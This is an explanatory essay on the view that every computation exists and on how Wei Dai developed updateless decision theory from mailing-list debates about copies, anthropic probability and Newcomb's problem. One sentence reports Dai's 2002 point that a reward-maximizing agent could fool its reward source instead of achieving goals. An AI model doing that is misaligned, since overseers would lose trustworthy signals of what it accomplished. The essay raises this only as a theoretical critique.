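# Updateless decision-making when every computation is realized somewhere

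## What does it mean to say that every computation exists?

The all-computations view is the claim that every possible computation exists. A detailed enough computation could describe a whole universe, including the people in it, so the view implies that a great many universes exist besides the one we observe. Philosophers, physicists and computer scientists have reached versions of it in different ways, often while asking why the world is the way it is.

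The view that every computation exists also creates a problem about choice, because anyone who accepts it believes that their own reasoning is happening in many universes at once, with different results in each. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) partly in response to this problem. An agent that follows UDT gives a weight to each universe it started out considering and picks the plan with the best weighted results across all of them, including those its evidence rules out.

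### Three versions of the claim

Philosophers use "possible worlds" to explain statements about what could have happened. On this account, "there could have been blue swans" is true if some possible world contains blue swans. Many of these philosophers think of the worlds as abstract descriptions, but David Lewis thought they were real places.

In *David Lewis*, an essay on Lewis's book *On the Plurality of Worlds*, Bricker explains that Lewis took each world to be a cosmos whose parts are all related to one another in space or time, but not to anything outside it. Nobody can travel or send a signal between worlds. Things in other worlds, including talking donkeys, are as solid as things in ours. The word "actual" works like "here", so speakers in every world are right to call their own world actual. Lewis believed in these worlds because they were useful. If there were enough of them, he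 could define "necessarily" as "in every world" and "possibly" as "in some world". He took a theory's usefulness as a reason to think it true, though he did not regard the case as decisive.

*The Mathematical Universe* (Tegmark, 2007) starts from a premise that most physicists would accept, that a physical reality exists independently of human beings. The physicist Max Tegmark argued that a complete description of such a reality would have to make sense to aliens or future supercomputers, so it could not use human words such as "particle". Without those words, only abstract items and the relations between them remain, which is what mathematicians call a structure. For example, one small structure has two items, 0 and 1, and the rules 0+0=0, 0+1=1, 1+0=1 and 1+1=0. Renaming the items "even" and "odd" doesn't change the structure, because the labels are not part of it. Tegmark then argued that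 two structures that match in every relation are the same structure, so a world that perfectly matches a structure is that structure.

That is a claim about our world alone. To cover other worlds, Tegmark took up a question from the physicist John Wheeler: even if we knew the final equations of physics, why would it be these equations and not others? Tegmark answered that no structure is privileged, and that every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. He called the totality of these structures the Level IV multiverse. (The less radical Levels I to III are regions of space too distant to see, regions with different physical constants, and the branches of quantum mechanics.) He described the idea as a mathematical form of Lewis's.

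In *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (1997), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber imagined a "Great Programmer" who writes one program that runs all possible universes. By "possible" he meant computable, meaning that time advances in separate steps and a finite number of bits (zeros and ones) describes the whole state of the universe at each step. A program can then output a universe's history as a string of symbols with a comma after each moment.

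The versions disagree about what exists and how much. Lewis's account doesn't require a world to follow rules that a computer could carry out. Tegmark's structures are timeless. He compared a structure to an entire videotape, whose inhabitants see one frame after another, and concluded that a computation only has to describe a universe, not play it forward. On his view, no computer has to run at all. The full description of our universe might fit on a memory stick, and he thought it would be absurd for the universe's reality to depend on whether that stick exists. Schmidhuber's universes unfold step by step as a machine computes them.

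Tegmark also suggested a narrower hypothesis, that the only structures that exist are those whose relations a computer could work out in a finite number of steps. This is closer to Schmidhuber's view, but it excludes continuous quantities, and Tegmark admitted that virtually every successful theory in physics uses them. Schmidhuber's discrete universes face a similar difficulty.

It is unclear how far apart the two men's views are. Schmidhuber observed in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* that a program listing all strings of symbols will eventually list every proof from every set of axioms, and that ordinary number theory can encode every computation, so each picture in a sense contains the other. Dai (1998), in a mailing-list message titled *algorithmic complexity of God*, called their ideas "similar and complementary" and noted that neither author had cited the other. The all-computations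 view is closest to Schmidhuber's version but has no programmer.

### How one program can run every program

A Turing machine is an abstract computer with a tape of squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. A machine with the single rule "if the square holds 0, write 1 and move right" turns a row of zeros into a row of ones. A universal Turing machine can run any program, including programs written for other computers. A laptop with unlimited memory would be an example.

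The length of a program in bits is the number of zeros and ones in it, so the program 0110 is four bits long. A short program can have a long output, such as a million zeros. But printing the results of a million coin tosses usually takes a program of about a million bits, because the tosses follow no pattern that would allow a shorter one.

A machine can run every finite program by listing them, shortest first, and interleaving their steps, a technique known as dovetailing. In Schmidhuber's schedule, the machine runs program 1 on every second step, program 2 on every second remaining step, and so on down the list. If it instead ran the programs one after another, it would get stuck on the first one that never stops, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify all such programs in advance.

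| Step of the machine | Program that runs | Instruction it carries out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Program 1 | first |
| 2 | Program 2 | first |
| 3 | Program 1 | second |
| 4 | Program 3 | first |
| 5 | Program 1 | third |
| 6 | Program 2 | second |
| 7 | Program 1 | fourth |
| 8 | Program 4 | first |

With this schedule, instruction *n* of program *k* runs at step (2*n* − 1) × 2^(*k* − 1). For example, the second instruction of program 3 runs at step 12. The step number is always finite, so the machine eventually runs every instruction of every program, and no program has to wait for another to finish. Programs far down the list run extremely slowly, but their inhabitants would not notice, because their clocks and thoughts slow down together.

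### Weights, and why they cannot all be equal

Reasoning about many universes requires specifying how much each one counts. A measure assigns weights to universes, computations or outcomes, and these weights are used the way probabilities usually are. For example, a measure might give universe A a weight of 1/2 and universes B and C weights of 1/4 each.

A prior is the weights an agent gives to hypotheses before it looks at the evidence. For example, it might give 1/2 to a coin being fair and 1/2 to it having two heads. Bayesian updating multiplies each weight by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the weights so they add up to one. If the coin lands heads, the weight on "fair" falls to 1/3 and the weight on "two heads" rises to 2/3. Expected utility is the sum of each outcome's value times its probability. A one-in-ten chance of $50 has an expected utility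 of 5 if a dollar is worth one unit.

A measure over all universes cannot treat them equally, though that would be the obvious choice, because there are infinitely many programs and their weights must add up to one. If each weight is zero, the total is zero. If each weight is the same positive number, however small, the total eventually passes one. At one in a trillion each, for example, the first two trillion programs already have a total weight of two. The same problem arises for a fair lottery over all the whole numbers. Wenmackers (2023), in *Uniform probability in cosmology*, traced it from the foundations of probability into present-day cosmology, where physicists meet it when they try to say what is typical in an infinite space. A reader's comment in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Tegmark's Mathematical Universe* shows how strange such a lottery would be. If two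 numbers are drawn, only finitely many numbers lie below the first, so someone who sees the first number should be certain that the second is larger, but someone who sees the second number first should be just as certain of the opposite.

If we count proportions instead, the answer can depend on the order in which we list things. In the usual order, half of all whole numbers are even. But if we list two odd numbers after every even one (2, 1, 3, 4, 5, 7, 6, 9, 11 and so on), only a third of the list is even, although no number is missing. It is much less obvious what the usual order would be for universes than for whole numbers.

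The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *God's Lottery* describes two consistent ways to allow a fair infinite lottery, both of which change the standard rules of probability. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian probability theorist, gave up the rule that an infinite collection's probability equals the sum of its members' probabilities, so every ticket can have probability zero while the whole lottery has probability one. Wenmackers and Leon Horsten gave each ticket an infinitesimal chance, larger than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive fraction.

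Anyone who keeps the standard rules of probability has to weigh universes unequally, for example with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to one. Schmidhuber made this point against Tegmark's early suggestion that all mathematical structures carry equal statistical weight. People who discuss all possible universes usually propose the universal distribution, which gives more weight to whatever a shorter program can produce.

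### Newcomb's problem

Weights and values do not settle what an agent should do, because decision theorists disagree about which probabilities to use. The standard illustration is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick presented in 1969, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise has left it empty. An agent following evidential decision theory asks how good the news of each choice would be. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected payoff is $990,000 given that the agent takes one box and $11,000 given that it takes both, so it takes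 one. An agent following causal decision theory asks only what its choice will cause. The money is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and either way taking the transparent box adds $1,000, so the agent takes both.

Newcomb's story leaves open how the predictor is so reliable. The predictor could run the agent's reasoning beforehand and see which choice results.

### One agent in many places

If the predictor does that, the agent's reasoning happens twice, once in the predictor's machine and once in front of the boxes. Each of these is an instance, which is a place in a universe or a program where an agent's decision computation runs. Similarly, two calculators working out 7 × 8 are two instances of one multiplication. If both work properly, they must both show 56.

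An agent can have several instances even without a predictor. Tegmark estimated that, if space is infinite and matter fills it as standard cosmology suggests, an exact copy of you lives about 10^(10^29) metres away. If every computation exists, you have many copies, because many programs produce the same history up to this moment and then diverge. Each of these programs contains someone with your memories who is reading this sentence. *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* (2016), which discusses the philosopher Bruno Marchal's program that runs all programs, concludes that "you cannot tell which computer program is you".

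An agent deciding whether to carry an umbrella might ask whether it will rain here. All its instances ask this question with the same memories and the same view of the clouds, but only some of them are about to get wet. "Here" therefore doesn't pick out one place, as it would if a single instance were asking. Further thought won't narrow it down, because every instance would have the same thought.

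The agent can still ask for a weighted answer. Schmidhuber applied Bayes's rule to the question "in which universe am I?" and found that, among the universes that contain you, the probability of being in a particular one is proportional to its prior weight. Suppose three universes contain the agent, with weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and it rains only in the one with weight 1/4. The probability of rain is then 1/4 divided by 7/8, which is 2/7. This calculation rests on two assumptions. The first is that each universe holds one instance of the agent, but a large universe might hold many. Hutter (2010), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, therefore insisted that an observer must be located within a universe as well as among universes. The second is that the agent is in exactly one of the three universes without knowing which. On the reading in *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited*,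 a person is made up of all the computations that share the same history so far, so there is no hidden fact about which one the person is in.

Choosing involves a difficulty that predicting does not, because all the agent's instances make the same decision about the umbrella, and that decision has consequences in all three universes. An agent that considers only the odds for "its" universe ignores most of those consequences.

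### Reasons for and against

The main reason to believe the view is that it leaves less to explain. If only one universe exists, something must explain why it exists and the others don't. No law of physics could do so, because the laws themselves need explaining. If every universe exists, Wheeler's question of why these equations hold and not others goes away, and our equations would serve roughly to identify which universe we are in. The same reasoning would explain why the physical constants seem suited to life, since observers can only find themselves in universes that allow observers. In *Tegmark's Mathematical Universe Defeats Most Proofs Of God's Existence*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander offers this reasoning as an alternative to the argument that such constants point to a creator.

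Schmidhuber made this point precise. Short programs are scarce, so almost all individual universes have no short description, but the program that runs every universe is very short. It therefore takes less information to specify all of them than to specify one picked at random, much as "all the whole numbers" is a shorter instruction than a particular number with a million patternless digits. This is a good argument if our universe contains a lot of genuine randomness, since a theory of our universe alone would have to list every random event. It is weaker if our universe is completely regular, because our universe alone would then have a short description too. Schmidhuber later predicted such regularity in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, where he suggested that seemingly random events such as radioactive decay come from a short, fast algorithm. The argument also measures simplicity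 by length of description, and someone who objects to positing extra universes will measure it differently.

Tegmark added that the view explains why mathematics is so useful in physics and that it predicts physicists will keep finding mathematical regularities. But anyone who thinks nature obeys mathematical laws expects the same, whether or not they believe in other universes.

One objection to the view is that it lacks direct evidence. Lewis's critics responded with what he called "the incredulous stare", and he accepted that the clash with common sense counted against his view. Some also objected that if everything happens somewhere, it no longer matters morally what anyone does. Scientists have been similarly skeptical of Tegmark's hypothesis. *The sounds of science* (2024), a review of physics, says the Level IV multiverse can inspire and entertain but calls it "far removed from normal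 science". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *This review of Max Tegmark's book also occurs infinitely often*, called the hypothesis "devoid of content".

Tegmark's defence is that nobody tests every prediction of a theory. Physicists believe what general relativity implies about the inside of black holes, where no one can look, because its predictions have held up wherever they can look. The principle is fair, but physicists trust general relativity because it made precise predictions that could have failed. Tegmark did name a finding that would refute his theory, a convincing demonstration of true randomness in the laws of physics, but it is hard to see what experiment could demonstrate that.

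Hutter made a different objection, that a theory of everything can be true and still predict nothing. Writing the whole numbers in binary one after another (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on) produces a string that contains every finite pattern of bits. If a finite string can encode our universe's entire history, the longer string contains that history. But nobody can use it to predict anything, because specifying where to look takes about as much information as writing out the history. Hutter thought Schmidhuber's collection of universes was better but open to the same objection, because finding our place in it would require identifying the program that generates our universe, which is as hard as finding an ordinary theory of physics. *Introducing the Computable Universe* (2012) also raises the question of how we would distinguish our universe from any other once we had run them all.

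The view does not come with a measure, which we would need to work out which universes to expect. A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog argued that this undermines all learning from experience. Among all possible universes, infinitely many match ours up to now and then turn to jelly a second later. Infinitely many also carry on as normal, and by the standard way of comparing infinite collections the two groups are the same size, so we would have no reason to expect the next second to be normal. Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten that any theory with infinitely many observers has this problem, and that unequal weights solve it. If simpler universes weigh more, the orderly continuations outweigh the jelly. He admitted that simplicity depends on the language in which one writes the programs, that nothing determines which language applies to the cosmos, and that "nobody has exactly solved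 this one yet". Tegmark had conceded much the same in 2007, but he replied that cosmologists have no agreed measure for ordinary inflating space either, so the gap cannot count against the Level IV multiverse in particular. An agent who wants to act on the view still lacks the weights that the calculation needs.

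## How did debates about all possible universes lead to updateless decision theory?

Wei Dai developed updateless decision theory over about twelve years in posts to mailing lists and a forum. He started in 1997 with a puzzle about what copied people should believe, and gradually came to think it was better to ask what they should do.

### The copying question

In September 1997 Dai joined the Extropians mailing list, whose members discussed future technologies such as the copying of minds, and described a thought experiment. You take a sleeping pill, and an experimenter tosses a fair coin while you sleep. If it lands heads, the experimenter makes an exact duplicate of you and wakes each of you in one of two identical rooms. If it lands tails, the experimenter makes no duplicate and you wake in one of those rooms. Either way, you cannot tell whether you are the original. Dai asked for the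 probability that you are the duplicate, the probability that the coin landed heads, and the probability of heads once the experimenter tells you that you are the original.

| Question | Yudkowsky's answer | Dai's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Are you the duplicate? | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Did the coin land heads? | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Did it land heads, given that you are the original? | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Eliezer Yudkowsky (1997), who later became known for his writing on AI, argued that you learn nothing about the coin from waking up, so heads still has probability 1/2. If the coin landed heads, you are equally likely to be the original or the duplicate, so the probability that you are the duplicate is 1/4. If you then learn that you are the original, you can rule out that case. This leaves 1/2 for tails and 1/4 for heads, so the probability of heads becomes 1/3.

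Dai (1997) worked backwards from the last question. Suppose you know you are the original, and the experimenter would have responded to heads by boiling a glass of water instead of duplicating you. You would put the probability of heads at 1/2. Dai thought a duplicate in another room should make no more difference to you than the water, so the answer to the last question is also 1/2. "Original after heads" and "original after tails" are then equally likely. After heads, you are as likely to be the duplicate as the original, so "duplicate after heads" is just as likely as the other two. Each has probability 1/3, so before you know whether you are the original, the probability of heads is 2/3.

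Dai admitted that both sets of answers are strange. Under his own, your answer changes from 1/2 before you fall asleep to 2/3 when you wake, although nobody has told you anything about the coin. Under Yudkowsky's, an original who can tell that he is the original wakes up believing that a fair coin probably landed tails.

Dai (1997) also appealed to betting. An original who puts heads at 1/3 should be willing to risk losing $3 on heads to win $1.50 on tails. But the coin lands heads half the time, so an experimenter who repeatedly offers this bet makes an average of 75 cents a run. Hal Finney (1997), a programmer, replied that once copying is possible, one could argue for judging a bet "per instance", by its outcome for each resulting person. If so, the right bet depends on whose winnings count, and calculating probabilities can't settle that.

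### Who might you have been?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom saw a connection with the Doomsday argument. If humanity survives for millions of years, people alive today will be among the earliest humans. Someone who reasons as if they were equally likely to be any human would find such an early position surprising and conclude that humanity probably won't last that long. This conclusion depends on the reference class, the set of observers you treat yourself as a random member of. It could be all humans, all conscious beings, or only those who have thought about the argument. Bostrom asked the list how to choose, and Dai (1997) answered that the copying question at least had a clear reference class, your potential duplicates. In a message that Dai (1997) quoted in a later reply, Bostrom objected that everyone outside the experiment belonged in it too.

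This matters because each set of answers follows from a different reference class, and nothing in the experiment determines which class is correct. If the class includes only the people in the rooms, you were certain to be one of them, so waking there gives you no evidence about the coin and the probability of heads stays at 1/2. If the class also includes a billion other people, you were about twice as likely to be in one of the rooms after heads as after tails, which raises the probability of heads to about 2/3.

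In January 1998 Dai started a mailing list and, in *ANNOUNCE* (1998), invited people to discuss "the idea that all possible universes exist". He recommended Bostrom's paper on the Doomsday argument, Schmidhuber's on the program that runs every universe, and an early one by Tegmark. He also suggested five questions. What is the set of all possible universes? What is a reasonable prior for the universe I am in? Why do we believe the future is more random than the past? Should we expect a universe to have many observers, perhaps infinitely many? How should we predict the future and reconstruct the past?

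Discussions on the "everything" list, as its members called it, made the copying question much more general. If all possible universes exist, everybody already has duplicates, and the choice of reference class affects every prediction anyone makes. But all five questions are about what exists or what to expect, not how to choose.

Within months, the debate turned to choice. In April 1998 Dai pointed out, in a passage that Bostrom (1998) quoted, that we normally define the effects of a choice as the events that would not have happened without it. If every universe exists, the whole collection is fixed, including how often you choose each way, so there is no alternative collection to compare it with. Bostrom asked why there couldn't be an alternative collection. He also argued that prediction would still work. Suppose an experimenter tosses two coins and copies the subject if both land heads.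 Across the four possible outcomes there will be five people, three of whom remember that the first coin landed heads. Two of those three will find that the second coin did too, so someone with that memory can put the chance at 2/3. This argument shows how to predict the coin, but it doesn't address Dai's question of what it means to affect anything.

### The oracle

Dai's first proposal, in January 1999, was still a rule about belief. Under this rule, which others later named UDASSA, you should reason as if the universal distribution had picked your present moment of experience at random. Two years after proposing it, Dai tried to do without any such rule.

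Dai (2001), in *no need for anthropic reasoning*, called the choice of reference class "a serious problem" for anthropic reasoning, which means drawing conclusions from the fact that you are one observer among many. He then imagined an oracle, a machine with no consciousness that answers questions in order to achieve some goal, such as the greatest social welfare. Most proposed reference classes include only conscious observers, so the oracle could not treat itself as a random member of one. It could still use a theory of everything, in three steps:

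1. It simulates all possible worlds and finds every instance of itself that has significant measure and is considering the same question.
2. For each possible answer, it works out roughly what would happen across all the worlds if every one of those instances gave that answer.
3. It gives the answer with the results it values most.

Dai argued that people can do the same. If someone offers you a bet on a coin that has already landed, you know that it landed heads in some worlds and tails in others, and that indistinguishable instances of you are in both. You can compare what happens if they all accept with what happens if they all refuse, without asking how likely it is that the coin landed heads in your world.

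The procedure also avoids the dispute of 1997. Suppose everyone who wakes in the copying experiment can take a bet that wins $3 if the coin landed heads and loses $4 if it landed tails. If everyone accepts, the two people in the heads-world win $6 between them, and the one person in the tails-world loses $4. With equal weights on the two worlds, accepting is worth $1 on average to an agent who cares about everyone's winnings. For an agent who cares only about the original's money, accepting loses 50 cents on average, because the original either wins $3 or loses $4. The first agent therefore bets as if heads had probability 2/3 and the second as if it had probability 1/2, and neither has to choose a reference class. Stuart Armstrong later developed this approach into a theory he named anthropic decision theory. He found that a few principles are enough to solve many such puzzles once the decision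 problem is fully specified.

Jacques Mallah, a physicist on the list, objected that the oracle still relied on measure, since it looks for instances with "significant measure". In his view, any reasonable goal, including social welfare, depends on the measure of conscious thoughts. Someone betting on the coin still needs to know whether the thought "I saw heads" has more measure than "I saw tails". Mallah divided the measure of each thought by the total and called the result its "effective probability", because it plays roughly the same role as probability in an ordinary decision. He agreed that deciding differs from finding things out, and that a goal can include observers whom a reference class excludes. But the agent would still have to identify conscious thoughts in a mathematical description of the world and measure them. He also warned that detailed simulations of all possible worlds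 would create conscious beings, even if the decision was only whether to buy one can of vegetables or two.

Dai replied that an agent can care about any property of "the entire structure of computation", including properties that don't involve consciousness. For example, an agent might value thoughts in simulated worlds differently from thoughts in its own world. The oracle could even ignore the beings it simulated, and he thought nobody could refute that value judgement on purely objective grounds. He added that anthropic reasoning cannot be separated from decision theory, because if your beliefs never affect what you do, you might as well believe anything.

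I think Dai and Mallah were each partly right. Dai removed the reference class, because the oracle never considers who it might have been, but Mallah was right that weights remain. If heads-worlds and tails-worlds have equal weight, a bet that wins $3 on heads and loses $1 on tails is worth $1 on average. If the tails-worlds have four-fifths of the weight, the same bet loses 20 cents on average. In *relevance of the real measure* (December 2001), Dai and Finney went on to argue about whether an agent may choose those weights for itself.

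### From copies to Newcomb's problem

The oracle was only a sketch, and Dai wanted a proper theory. In *decision theory papers*, Dai (2002) asked who else on the list was interested in decision theory "as it relates to the all universes hypothesis" and recommended two papers. In one, the economist Barton Lipman modelled agents who do not know everything that follows from what they know. This matters because, if every mathematical structure exists, an agent who knew all of mathematics would already know its own choice and have nothing left to decide. In the other, the physicist David Deutsch argued that quantum theory needs no special rule about probability, because its practical consequences follow from its other rules and the parts of decision theory that do not mention probability. If Deutsch is right, an agent can make sensible bets even when every outcome happens.

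Marcus Hutter responded with his own model of an ideal agent, which Schmidhuber had already mentioned in reply to the oracle. Hutter's agent exchanges signals with an environment and tries to collect as much reward from it as possible. Dai (2002) objected that this hides the agent's real goals in whatever part of the environment gives the rewards. A clever agent could fool that part and collect rewards without achieving anything, much as a drug user does. Such a model also could not explain why people care about things they will never observe, such as what happens after they die. Dai concluded that the agent's preferences must be about the internal state of the world. This became a feature of the 2009 theory, in which an agent has preferences about how whole programs run.

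That summer, Dai argued in *self-sampling assumption is incorrect* (2002) against the rule that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all observers. In the simplest version of his example, two copies, A and B, of a person must each choose option 1 or option 2 without knowing which copy they are. Their choices win prizes for the original person.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
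| A's choice wins | a good television | a worse television |
| B's choice wins | a stereo | a good television |

The original prefers either television to the stereo, but would rather have a television and a stereo than two televisions. A copy who thinks "I am equally likely to be A or B", and considers only the prize its own choice would win, picks option 2, because even the worse television is better than a stereo. Both copies do this, so the original ends up with two televisions. A copy who thinks of itself as both A and B sees that option 1 brings a television and a stereo.

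Dai withdrew the attack within two weeks. He had realized that the self-sampling rule also recommends option 1 if each copy takes the other's choice into account, as game theory requires. He had also found a case in which thinking of yourself as both people seemed wrong. In the prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In Dai's version, they get one year each if both cooperate and five years each if both defect. If only one defects, he gets three months and the other gets ten years. Each prisoner serves less time by defecting, whatever the other does. Dai supposed that both prisoners had forgotten which one they were. If each thought of himself as both, they would cooperate, and Dai didn't see why amnesia should make that difference.

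Finney replied by supposing that the two prisoners are the same deterministic program, running twice. The other player then has "no more freedom to behave differently than does an image in a mirror", so only two of the four outcomes are possible, and the one in which both cooperate is better. Finney applied the same idea to Newcomb's problem, with a predictor that runs the agent's program once before filling the boxes and again afterwards. The agent can't tell which run it is in, so Finney thought there was at least a 50% chance that its choice determines what is in the boxes, which might justify taking one box even for someone who considers only what a choice causes. Dai agreed about identical programs and thought the agent should regard itself as both runs, so that its choice is certain to affect the money.

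Two problems from ordinary decision theory had thus turned out to be about instances. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Dai later judged that Finney's message came "pretty close" to some of the ideas behind Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. But neither man followed it up at the time.

### An agent that does not update

The theory's most distinctive feature appeared in a February 2003 message from Dai (2003) to Yudkowsky. Dai imagined a computer that prints the millionth binary digit of pi, but prints the wrong digit in 1% of the branches of the multiverse. You see a 0 and have to guess the true digit, and you are rewarded if you are right and punished if you are wrong. Someone who cares about their own future applies Bayes's rule and becomes 99% confident that the digit is 0. Dai compared this person with an "altruist-Platonist", who cares about everyone in a timeless reality.

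The altruist still thinks that 0 and 1 are equally likely. He uses the printout to work out what share of his instances are in his position. If the digit is 0, 99% of them (by measure) see a 0, and if it is 1, only 1% do. Guessing 0 is therefore equally likely to reward the 99% or punish the 1%, which gives the same 99-to-1 odds that the other person reached by updating. If the altruist updated as well, he would count the evidence twice and act as if the odds were 9,801 to 1. Dai called this "a very alien way of reasoning" and wasn't sure that any human could practise it in daily life.

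Dai (2006), in *proper behavior for a mathematical substructure*, combined these ideas into an ideal procedure. The agent identifies the mathematical structure that corresponds to itself, finds the larger structures that contain it, and decides which of them it cares about. It then deduces what each option would lead to in each structure it cares about, and takes the option whose consequences it prefers overall. The main addition to the oracle of 2001 is that the agent decides which universes to care about. Dai thought the procedure made the difference between physical and mathematical existence irrelevant to choice, because an agent couldn't tell which of the structures containing it were physical, and he saw no reason why it must ignore the rest.

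Others on the list were unconvinced. Brent Meeker said that the agent seemed to be both a structure and something outside it making decisions. Dai answered that the structure itself makes the decision. It can't deduce its decision in advance, because if it had a method for doing so, it could use the method on itself and then do the opposite of what it had deduced. Bruno Marchal objected that no agent can identify the structure that corresponds to it, and that infinitely many structures would contain it anyway. Dai had already granted that the steps might be impossible for human beings, and offered them only as an ideal. He later called this message "a 2006 proto-UDT".

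In September 2007, Dai (2007) explained in *against UD+ASSA, part 1* that he had moved away from UDASSA because what matters in a decision is the measure of the outcomes he cares about, not "my" measure.

### The 2009 post and its sources

Yudkowsky started the forum LessWrong in February 2009, and decision theory soon became a regular subject there. In March, Vladimir Nesov posed the problem of counterfactual mugging, in which an agent does better on average if it is willing to pay after losing a coin toss. Yudkowsky had mentioned his "timeless decision theory" but had not published it. In August, Dai wrote in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) that since Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish the theory "any time soon", he would combine ideas from the forum with some of his own.

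Like the oracle, his agent traces what each possible output would lead to in all the programs it cares about, without updating. It also considers programs that are not copies of it but whose behaviour follows logically from its output. The Level IV multiverse was the last of Dai's three examples, after counterfactual mugging and a problem about drawing balls from an urn. But he suggested making it "the default setting for a general decision theory", because we can't rule out that all mathematical structures exist, and might care about them even if they don't exist physically. Within a week, Yudkowsky posted a summary of his own theory, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), in which an agent chooses as though it controlled the output of an abstract computation.

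In *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (2012), Dai listed ten problems without ranking them. The messages above show where he had encountered most of them.

| Problem on Dai's list | Background |
|---|---|
| Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about waking once or twice depending on a coin | The 1997 copying question |
| Uncertainty about where, when or who you are | The 1997 copying question, then the "everything" list |
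| How to decide if all possible worlds exist | The "everything" list |
| What decisions are, and which consequences count | The exchange with Bostrom in 1998 |
| Quantum immortality and suicide | Debates about many worlds |
| Whether we live in a computable universe | Debates about priors over universes |
| How an agent can care about the world beyond its own inputs | The discussion of Hutter's agent in 2002 |
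| Uncertainty about mathematics | Lipman's paper and work on ideal AI programs |
| Newcomb's problem | Academic decision theory, then Finney and Yudkowsky |
| The prisoner's dilemma | Game theory, then Finney and Yudkowsky |

One reader doubted that quantum immortality belonged on the list, arguing that any decision theory can handle it once you know what you value. Dai replied that before he had the theory, he was unsure how the state of the universe could depend on anyone's decisions. He had even considered the idea that a decision changes nothing and only selects the branch in which your consciousness continues. He also told another reader that when he posed the copying question in 1997, he had "no interest in AI at all".

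The all-universes debate seems to have been the main source of the theory. Six of the ten problems belong to that debate or to the earlier question about copying, and Dai had the central procedure by 2006, three years before LessWrong existed. The forum gave him a reason to write the theory down, new problems to test it on, and a more precise account of how one program's behaviour can depend on another's.

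Someone who rejects the all-computations view can still accept updateless decision theory, and would apply it to fewer universes. Dai's treatment of counterfactual mugging uses a single short program, and other people reached similar ideas in different ways. The *Timeline of decision theory* mentions the philosopher David Gauthier, who argued in 1994 for choosing whole policies, and Christopher Meacham, who proposed a procedure similar to Dai's in 2010.

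## How does an updateless agent choose when all programs run?

The agent in the 2009 version of Dai's theory is a computer program. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, he asked readers to imagine being such a program, S, with access to its own source code. S receives an input X, a string of bits that contains all its memories and sensor data, and has to return an output Y, which is its decision. For a household robot, X might include this morning's camera image of the clouds, and Y might be "take the umbrella".

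### What an output changes

S always returns the same output for the same input. If it returns "take the umbrella" on X, every program that runs S on X as a step continues from that output. Dai called the resulting differences in how these programs run computational consequences. Suppose a program P simulates a town and runs S on X to determine what the town's robot does. S can work out the computational consequences of its options by following P onward from that step twice, once with the umbrella and once without it.

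S's output can also affect programs that never run S. Suppose another program runs S′, which was written by a different programmer in a different language but always returns what S returns. What that program does next also depends on S's output. Dai called these effects logical consequences. S′ doesn't have to match S completely. It might return only the first bit of S's output, or agree with S on only some inputs. In each case the two programs are logically dependent, although neither causes the other to do anything.

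In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) compared this to two calculators of different designs, which give the same answer to every sum if both work. Similarly, a reliable predictor in Newcomb's problem has a model of the agent's reasoning, so its prediction depends on the result of that reasoning. The correlation is different in their example of an imaginary lesion that makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer. Smokers get more cancer, but the lesion contains no model of anyone's reasoning, so deciding to smoke doesn't make a person more likely to have the lesion. An agent following their theory, a close relative of UDT, takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the lesion problem.

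### The procedure

Dai treated a physical universe as one more program, which runs S somewhere inside it. An execution history is the complete record of what a program does when it runs, so a universe's execution history includes everything that happens there. S then chooses as follows:

1. Its programmer gives it a list of programs it cares about, P1, P2, P3 and so on, and a utility function that assigns a value to every combination of their execution histories.
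2. It receives an input X.
3. For each possible output Y, it estimates how probable each combination of histories is if it returns Y on X.
4. For each Y, it multiplies the value of every combination by that probability and adds up the results.
5. It returns the Y with the highest total.

S can't follow every program to the end, so in step 3 it relies on what Dai called a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that forms beliefs about mathematical facts S has not proved. He did not say how this subroutine would work or how to translate human preferences into step 1. People care about things like friends and sunsets, and have never ranked the execution histories of programs.

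The utility function is simpler if S's preferences about each program don't depend on what happens in the others. Each program then has a weight, and the value of a combination of histories is the weighted sum of the values S assigns to each one. The procedure leaves open where the weights should come from.

S chooses its output without working out which instance it is. If P1 runs S on X twice and P2 runs it once, S considers the effects of its output in all three places. It would gain nothing from estimating the odds of being in each, because it is choosing for all of them. This was already true of the oracle Dai described in 2001. But the utility function cannot express a preference about which instance gets something. Dai later listed this as an open problem in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, because people do seem to have such preferences. For example, most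 people about to be copied would care which of the two was going to be tortured.

### A multiverse of three programs

Suppose S cares about three programs, with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and can return A or B. The remaining 1/8 belongs to programs that S can't affect. Nobody in P1 receives the input X, and nothing in it depends on S.

| Program | Weight | Value if S returns A | Value if S returns B |
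|---|---|---|---|
| P1, which never runs S | 1/2 | 40 | 40 |
| P2, which runs S on X | 1/4 | 10 | 4 |
| P3, which runs S on X | 1/8 | 0 | 20 |
| Weighted total | | 22.5 | 23.5 |

S returns B, which makes P2 worse by 6 × 1/4 = 1.5 but improves P3 by 20 × 1/8 = 2.5.

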